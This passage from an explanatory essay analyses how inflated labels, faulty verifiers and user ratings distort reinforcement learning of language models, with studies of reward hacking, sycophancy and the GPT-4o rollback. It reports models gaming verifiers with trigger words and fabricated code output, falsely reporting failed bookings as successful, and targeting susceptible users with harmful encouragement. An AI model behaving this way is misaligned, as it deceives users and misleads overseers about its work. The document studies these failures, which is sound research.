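| Hard to check | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.70 |

The checkable action might be a reply that links to the bank's record of the refund, and the other might assure the customer that the money is on its way. A learner that treats the reports as accurate picks the assurance and succeeds a third less often than it would by sending the link.

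More data makes this mistake more likely. After 100 trials of each action, the worse one leads about 88% of the time, and after 1,000 it practically always does. The false-positive rate doesn't have to be as high as 50% for this to happen. If the rate is 5% for the checkable action, a rate above about 37% for the other action is enough to reverse their order. Discounting all reported successes equally would still leave the worse action ahead.

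Missed successes can do the same damage. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses a program that learns from past decisions which people to accept for a job or a loan. The labels for one group are accurate, but in a disadvantaged group the labellers mark some suitable people as unsuitable. Suppose two-thirds of the people in that group who look suitable really are. If the labellers wrongly reject more than a quarter of these suitable people, fewer than half of those who look suitable have a positive label. The rule that best fits the data then rejects everyone in the group, however much data there is. As with inflated labels, the damage occurs because the error rate differs between the things the learner has to compare.

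### An honest option among inflated ones

Inflation can mislead a learner even when reporters treat every attempt alike, if the learner can also choose not to attempt the task. Suppose the support assistant can either answer a ticket or admit that it can't and pass the customer to a specialist. The developers give a handover a reward of 0.5 because they think it is worth half as much as solving the problem. The software logs handovers automatically, so nobody inflates them.

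With accurate labels, the assistant should answer whenever its chance of success is above 50%. But if operators mark 30% of failures as successes and 10% of successes as failures, an answer with a chance *p* of success earns 0.3 + 0.6*p* on average, which is more than 0.5 whenever *p* is above one-third. The assistant therefore learns to answer tickets it should hand over, those where its chance of success is between 33% and 50%. The problem is worse if admitting failure earns nothing, because an answer with no chance of success still earns 0.3 on average.

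Strictly speaking, this inflation is differential, because handing over is one of the available actions. This is easy to overlook because checking the operators' marks would show the same error rates for every kind of answer.

A similar problem arises when gains come from people's reports but losses come from an exact count. In 1943, American commanders compared exact bomber losses with inflated claims of German fighters shot down. Even if crews had overclaimed to the same degree on every raid, raids would have looked too attractive compared with keeping the bombers at home.

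### What comparisons cancel

Some training methods are unaffected by a rater's general tendency to praise. In the usual reward model for pairs of replies, the probability that a rater prefers the first reply depends only on the difference between the two scores, *r*₁ − *r*₂. If a generous rater adds a bonus *c* to both scores, the difference stays the same, since (*r*₁ + *c*) − (*r*₂ + *c*) = *r*₁ − *r*₂.

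The same cancellation occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models to reason. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. Replies above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Most versions also divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, apply the subtraction to the reported-rate formula. It removes *a* and leaves the true signal multiplied by *J*, so uniform inflation weakens the signal without changing its direction.

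Since the algorithm compares replies only with others to the same prompt, it also tolerates some leniency that varies between prompts. For example, operators may pass half of all failed refund tickets but hardly any failed password resets. Every reply to the refund ticket benefits equally, so the better replies still score higher. Leniency that varies between replies to the same ticket does not cancel out. If a group contains equal numbers of the two replies in the table above, its average reported rate is 0.66. The checkable reply scores 0.04 below that average and the assurance 0.04 above it, so training still favours the worse reply.

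### How far a small bias can move a policy

The usual way to keep a policy close to its original model during training is to subtract a penalty from its reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the old and new versions are to give each reply. Training therefore changes the policy's behavior only where the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty.

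Suppose the assistant's replies are either confident or hesitant, and confident ones earn an extra reward *d* purely because operators pass more of their failures. The original model is confident in a share *s*₀ of its replies. Training looks for the new share *s* that maximises

*sd* − β[ *s* log(*s*/*s*₀) + (1 − *s*) log((1 − *s*)/(1 − *s*₀)) ]

The first term is the extra reward, and the expression in brackets is the KL divergence. At the best value of *s*, a small increase gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty:

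*d* = β[ log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − log(*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)) ]

Rearranging this gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = exp(*d*/β) × *s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)

The extra reward therefore multiplies the odds of a confident reply by exp(*d*/β). If neither kind of reply can solve a set of tickets, but operators pass 25% of the confident replies and 5% of the hesitant ones, then *d* = 0.2, and with β = 0.1 the odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The table shows the effect on a model that originally gave confident replies 10% of the time.

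| Strength of the penalty, β | Odds multiplied by | Share of confident replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

Halving β squares the multiplier. These shares assume that training runs until nothing more can be gained, and real runs often stop earlier. A stronger penalty limits the bias, but it limits real improvements just as much, since an extra 0.2 has the same effect whether it comes from better answers or from lenient operators.

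### Why the highest score is often an error

Selection adds its own bias, even when scores are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose a developer generates 100 replies, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the reply's true value plus an error. The winner probably has an above-average value, but its error probably also raised its score, since both help a reply win.

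The next table gives the expected result when value and error are independent and normally distributed. The unit is the standard deviation of the true values, and the average reply has a value of 0.

| Typical size of error | True value of the winner | Error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

In the bottom row, four-fifths of the winner's apparent quality is error. The selected reply is still better than average, and with errors of this kind, selecting from a larger pool would yield an even better one.

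*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the average true value keeps rising as a developer demands ever higher scores depends on how common large errors are. If very large errors are extremely rare, as in the normal distribution, the true value keeps rising, provided that it has no upper limit. If large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the gain eventually disappears and the selected outputs are no better on average than unselected ones, because nearly every extreme score belongs to an ordinary output with a very large error. A KL penalty may not help, because the policy can produce such outputs just often enough to raise its average score while remaining close to the original model.

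The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring. But their results on selection assume that the error is independent of the true value, which they think is not the case in practice. Inflated labels violate this assumption because only a failure can be falsely labeled a success.

A yes-or-no label can't produce an extreme score, but it does limit how accurate the replies selected by it can be. On the hard queue described earlier, only 90 of the 360 tickets marked "solved" had been solved, so a reply with that mark was correct 25% of the time. If each mark is an independent judgment with the same error rates, generating a thousand replies to a ticket instead of ten makes it more likely that at least one will be marked "solved", but a reply with that mark still has only a 25% chance of being correct.

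Training can also improve a policy for a while and then make it worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained policies in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, using rewards that only partly matched the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training optimized the imperfect reward more strongly.

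The explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction of movement. Early in training, the policy is inside the solid and can move straight towards higher imperfect reward, which usually raises the true reward too. Once it reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the imperfect reward may lower the true one. A support assistant could similarly begin by solving more of the easy tickets and then, when those run out, find better ways to end the conversation on hard ones. But in most of the experiments the true reward did not fall, so longer training does not always do harm.

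### Rewards that are never contradicted

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, laid out the general theory of false rewards. Most reinforcement learning methods could already cope with noisy rewards that were right on average, but Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, every situation has a true reward and an observed one, and the two can differ by any amount. In one of their examples, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives its highest reading for as long as the robot stays there.

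"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no learner can do well without some assumption about which rewards might be false. The proof pairs any world with a second one in which the true rewards are reversed and the errors exactly hide the change. The learner observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and any gain in one is a loss in the other. Its worst-case shortfall in true reward is therefore at least half of the largest shortfall possible. For example, a robot that observes high reward for standing in the shower and for baking cakes can't rule out that the shower reward is true and the cake reward is the mistake.

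Assuming that false rewards are rare doesn't solve the problem. In another construction, at most two situations have false rewards and the learner can move freely between all of them. After exploring, it settles on the situation that looks best, which may be the worst. With 100 situations, it can lose up to 99% of the available reward in the long run, even if it knows that some rewards are false and tries to allow for them. These constructions are worst cases, so we can infer little from them about how often a real system would fail.

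An ordinary learner sees the reward for a situation only while it is in that situation. If the observed reward is too high, the learner stays there and nothing corrects the error, much as nothing corrected the German belief that British airfields were out of action.

Everitt and colleagues show that evidence from other situations can remove the problem. If at most *q* situations give false evidence, and the learner can observe the reward for a given situation from more than 2*q* of them, the majority must be right. With one false source, three sources are enough. However, the sources have to err independently. Nine operators who read the same transcript will probably make the same mistake about whether the refund arrived, so their agreement would add very little evidence.

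### Training that survived false labels

Recent experiments have tested these ideas on language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a *verifier* checks each answer, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running code on a set of tests. Researchers can add errors to a reliable verifier, train a model on the results and then measure the damage with the original verifier. The verifiers have no stake in the outcome, so these experiments show how false labels affect a model, but not how often people supply them.

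In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs while flipping verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. The table gives the averages of five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
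| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and lost almost all its ability when it was slightly negative. In the mathematical model that Rad and colleagues propose, any positive *J* eventually leads to the same result as perfect labels, so random errors only slow learning down. Their runs stopped after 1,410 training steps, too early to confirm this. The prediction fails under a KL penalty, because the policy then settles where the penalty balances the effect of the reward. That effect is weaker when *J* is lower, so longer training cannot make up the difference.

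With *J* at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper's formula, which divides *J* by the standard deviation of the rewards to give the pull towards correct answers, suggests why. At the start about 87% of the programs are wrong, so a verifier that passes 70% of wrong programs gives many rewards more or less at random. The standard deviation is then about 0.44, compared with 0.19 when the only errors are false negatives, so the pull is more than twice as strong with false negatives. The advantage would reverse late in training, once most programs were correct, but these models never reached that stage.

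Another programming experiment found even more tolerance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes swapped passed and failed test results for the whole group of replies to a problem. Their main model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.890 with clean labels. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted and within about two points at 30%, but did much worse from 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these small differences, and at 20% the data are consistent with a loss of nearly three points.

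Inverting every label in a group does relatively little harm. It exactly reverses the push that a problem gives the model, but Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so correct pushes outnumbered reversed ones. When they instead corrupted the labels on 10% of individual replies, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 for clean labels at the same stage. If every reply to a problem is wrong, inverting all the labels gives equal rewards and no push, but inverting one gives a wrong reply a higher reward than the rest, and the model learns to imitate it.

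The same paper replaced the tests with language models that judged whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a large judge and 0.704 with a small one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made.

### Training that failed

The random errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* changed each time a problem was seen, whereas errors in an answer key stay the same. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), models trained on incorrect answers to mathematics problems did 8–10% worse than models trained on correct ones. Real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a task that involves turning questions into database queries.

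Zhu and Kang also dispute earlier reports that models could learn from data that was 100% wrong, because they found correct answers in it. Correct answers are easy to include by mistake. Gupta and Joshi note that when Zhu and Kang built a set of labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% of the labels were right.

The worst failures come from errors that a model can learn to cause. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a different fault in the verifier each time. The models at first answered about 21% and 16% of problems correctly.

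| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B correct after training | OLMo3-7B correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

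The Qwen model scored about three points lower when its verifier passed a random half of all wrong answers. It lost its ability to do the task when the verifier instead rewarded a single word. This is an extreme form of differential inflation, because a wrong answer passes exactly when it contains the word. The false-positive rate starts low because few replies contain the word, but it rises towards 100% as the model learns to use it, which brings *J* close to zero.

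The two words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A reply can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. Once nearly every reply opened that way, they all received full reward, so none was better than its group's average and learning stopped. With "python", the models began writing code in their replies, and since they couldn't run it, they made up the output.

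Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 50 three-word phrases. The result depended on how common a phrase was at the start and on whether replies containing it were more or less accurate than average. Replies with "reason step by" and replies with "let me verify" were about equally inaccurate, but "reason step by" appeared in 13% of replies and "let me verify" in only 6%. Rewarding "reason step by" left a model that repeated its instructions and got 2% of answers right. "Let me verify" disappeared during training and did almost no harm, and that model got 89% of answers right.

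A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the model. In one comparison, a verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number, whether too high or too low. Of these, a stricter verifier accepted only the ones on one side of the correct number. The stricter verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, probably because it steadily pushed their answers in one direction.

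False negatives that follow a rule are usually less harmful, because the model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to do the sums in Chinese.

### What separates the two sets of results

Gupta and Joshi conclude that accounting for the type of error resolves most of the apparent contradictions. Random label flips still leave correct answers with a higher average reward. A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time a question comes up, and in Zhu and Kang's experiments it was often a mistake the model already tended to make. According to the review, the performance loss there grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A fault that the model can trigger is worse still, because the model learns to trigger it more often.

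In the support shop, training can average out an operator's occasional clicks on the wrong row. But if operators treat silence as success, the assistant can learn to write replies that end the conversation.

Faults that nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Yulai Zhao and colleagues in which a language model judge tended to accept replies that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But a model doesn't exploit every weakness. In an experiment by C. Zhang that they also describe, incomplete tests passed some faulty programs and raised the training reward by about eight points. Accuracy on new problems was unaffected, and the number of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps.

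The evidence that models tolerate false rewards is weakened by coming largely from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test when researchers gave it random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. It may have seen many of the test questions before, since it could often complete them from the first 60% of the text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a model that improves on random rewards is a poor test of how much harm false ones do. Other models can be more fragile. When 40% of questions gave inverted rewards, Qwen2.5-7B finished only about four points below its score with clean labels, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

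## User ratings as a reward

Most of the verifiers in those experiments were programs, but no program can check the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot. Users react to those answers, and developers can record huge numbers of these reactions at almost no cost. Several companies now train their models on them.

### What a reaction records

| Reaction | What the user did | What else it could mean |
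|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Pressed a button after reading a reply | The reply was pleasant or sounded right |
| Heart emoji | Held a finger on a message and chose a heart | Thanks, or goodbye |
| Continued chat | Sent another message | The last reply didn't solve the problem |
| Accepted edit | Pressed a key to insert suggested code | The code looked right, or was quicker to fix than to write |
| Edit still in place later | Left the code alone | Nobody has run it yet |

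RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to train a code-completion model on its users' choices. The editor records a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer first edits something else or lets ten seconds pass. Ten seconds is long enough to see whether a suggestion matches what the programmer was about to type, but usually too short to find out whether the code works.

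The consequences of advice can take days to appear. The shop's customer might give a thumbs-up on Monday to a reply saying that the refund is on its way, then find on Friday that it never arrived. By then nothing prompts them to change the rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated summaries to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent relatives, partners or love interests a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Before sending the message, they might honestly have praised the draft.

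Users also can't check much of what a chatbot tells them. They often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can judge whether a reply is clear and polite more easily than whether it is true. And people like to hear that they are right, so they may rate an agreeable reply higher even when they are wrong.

### How far users have a stake

Users gain nothing from giving a thumbs-up, whereas pilots got credit for their victories. If anything, users have a reason to rate accurately, because their ratings may improve the answers they get later. The term "interested reporter" therefore poorly describes someone asking a simple question, such as how long to boil an egg.

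It fits better when the question is about the user. Someone who asks whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner probably wants the answer to be yes. Their stake is in the answer rather than the rating, but it can still affect the rating, just as a pilot's hopes could affect his claim.

Some reactions aren't reports of success. A user who sends a heart may only be saying goodbye, but a developer who stores it as a 1 treats it as a report of success. The resulting labels can be inflated even though the user had no stake in them and made no mistake.

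### Agreement in early preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effect of human ratings on sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five adjusted their answers to please the user. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

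"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings encourage models to agree with users. It used 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which paid crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

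Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a higher score to a reply that endorsed the misconception than to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the endorsement was a persuasive reply selected from 4,096 candidates, while the correction was a short statement with no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the endorsement, but the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise as false.

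Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning on these scores, but two kinds decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Ratings therefore seem to have been one cause among several.

### Simulated users who could be won over

The crowdworkers in that dataset played the part of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what might happen if developers trained directly on users' own ratings. They had other language models play the users and, after each round of conversations, used the ratings to retrain Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training.

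| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with faulty software | No mention of the error | Say that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers |
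| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme opinions |

The researchers designed simulated users who would reward bad behaviour, so part of this result was built in. But they did not build in how quickly the model found the harmful replies. It started out almost entirely well behaved, yet it found them within a few rounds just by sampling its own answers. The booking case is the most realistic because it doesn't require gullible users. The assistant received the error message but the user couldn't see it, so even a sensible person might have thanked the assistant for a booking that had failed.

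In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of everyone else, while sound advice gets one from 50% and 70%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the three possible strategies earn these approval rates:

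| Strategy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 70.4% |

Targeting raises overall approval by less than one point, which a developer would hardly notice. But in conversations with susceptible users it raises approval by 40 points, so training reinforces it. Paid raters are less exposed to targeting, because the model generally has no information about the person who will rate it.

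The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from reporting false successes. But the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

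The users in these experiments were simulated, and real users may rarely reward harmful advice as reliably. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. The results show that a model can learn to target susceptible users if those users reveal their susceptibility and their ratings reward the behavior, but a simulation can't establish how many such users exist.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

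The following April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

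Before release, the new version generally scored well on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against a few people's impressions, and it decided to release the update.

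The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval without being more helpful would have scored better on those ratings. American officers made the same mistake after the Meaulte raid in 1942, when they checked doubtful claims by questioning the same crews again.

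The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained that the model was obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI described more worrying behaviour, saying the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

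In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the model's personality. In the fuller account, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates.

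This is the best-known case of user ratings apparently making a product worse, but the evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The company caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious, and a milder shift could have lasted much longer.

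### How people rate flattering answers

Later experiments measured the appeal of flattery directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every post chosen, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

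In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person asking about it, and saw a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply or chatbot | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
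|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A rating taken at the end of the chat would therefore have rewarded the version that left people less willing to apologise. However, the study measured people's intentions, and the researchers couldn't know who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so standing firm may sometimes have been the right choice.

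The quality ratings rose by the same 9% whether the quarrel was imagined or real. If people overrated flattery mainly because of a personal stake, the rise should have been larger for their own quarrels. People may find a supportive reply better even when it supports somebody else. This is weak evidence because the two experiments differed in other ways, but it is another reason to be cautious about calling users interested reporters.

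Real ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message in a relationship. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The risky replies may not have caused the higher ratings, since people who rely heavily on an assistant may rate it generously anyway.

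Waiting for the consequences would not always correct such ratings. In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Many seem to have acted on these theories by ending relationships or confronting people, and most still believed them afterwards.

But many users dislike flattery when they notice it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found the praise irritating and wanted the model to get to the point. One tested it with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation and said it helped. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so annoyed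 users are probably overrepresented. The users' complaints are still compatible with the experiments, since the participants may not have recognised a supportive reply as flattery.

### Whether the ratings are to blame

A rater who prefers a reply that agrees with the user isn't rewarding sycophancy if the user is right, for example in saying that Paris is the capital of France. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta separated correct agreement from sycophancy. They took three sets of human comparisons and had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

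| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed in 2023. Its raters preferred agreeable replies, but the preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This weakens the explanation that people teach models to flatter because they always prefer agreement.

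Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its raters are real users with their own questions, and their preference for agreement was strongest when a moral claim was invalid. This fits the idea that users with a personal stake reward the answer they want. But the datasets also differ in their instructions and the models they compare, so the stake may not be the reason.

A small preference in the ratings can still have a noticeable effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a false belief. Suppose that before training a share *p* of the replies to a question agree with the user's mistake, and that the reward model scores those replies higher than corrections by *g* on average. If training moves the policy only slightly, then

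change in share of agreeing replies ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × *g* ÷ β

where β is again the price of moving away from the original model. With *g* = 0.02 and β = 0.1, a model that agrees half the time will agree about five points more often. A model that agrees only 1% of the time will do so about 0.2 points more often. Light training on biased ratings therefore does most damage on questions where the model is already wavering.

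Under heavier training, the average reward gap between agreeable and other replies no longer reliably predicts whether sycophancy will increase. A few agreeable replies with extremely high scores can increase it even if agreeable replies score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues ran computational experiments with various models, datasets and artificially added biases. They found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed behaviour in every set-up.

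Sycophancy can also arise without user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of a language model judge, whose instructions either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges emphasised the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those whose judges favoured the opposite. They had picked the 20 values most likely to produce this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

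In a separate test that involved no training, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, and by 21 points in the most sensitive model. A product's flattery is therefore not proof that its ratings were inflated. The result also suggests a risk in OpenAI's promise of more personalisation, because a model given more information about its user may agree with them more.

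### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Meta used the hearts that people can attach to messages from its assistant, Meta AI, partly because hearts were linked to people coming back. A new user whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But people who already like the assistant will probably give more hearts and also return more often, so this doesn't show that earning a heart brings anyone back.

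About one message in a thousand received a heart. The team built a training set of a million replies, oversampled so that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a 0, however good it was. Most users never react, so the labels missed nearly all the successes, and only a very large dataset could make up for that.

The reward model was very good at predicting how often real users would send a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

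Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with separate rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
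| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It is statistically solid, but the 9.7% gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

Training on user reactions can go wrong even when the reactions are sincere. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training rewarded the model for saying goodbye, as if that had caused the heart. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

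The team mainly addressed the problem by keeping the weight low. At a weight of 0.1, the model did not repeat its goodbyes, although it still used the word nearly three times as often as before. The team also suggested rewarding hearts only for replies that already scored well on helpfulness, but had not tried it. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the reward model's training data had barely reduced its bias against refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

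### Training on accepted code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has reported better results. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, its expected reward is

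0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

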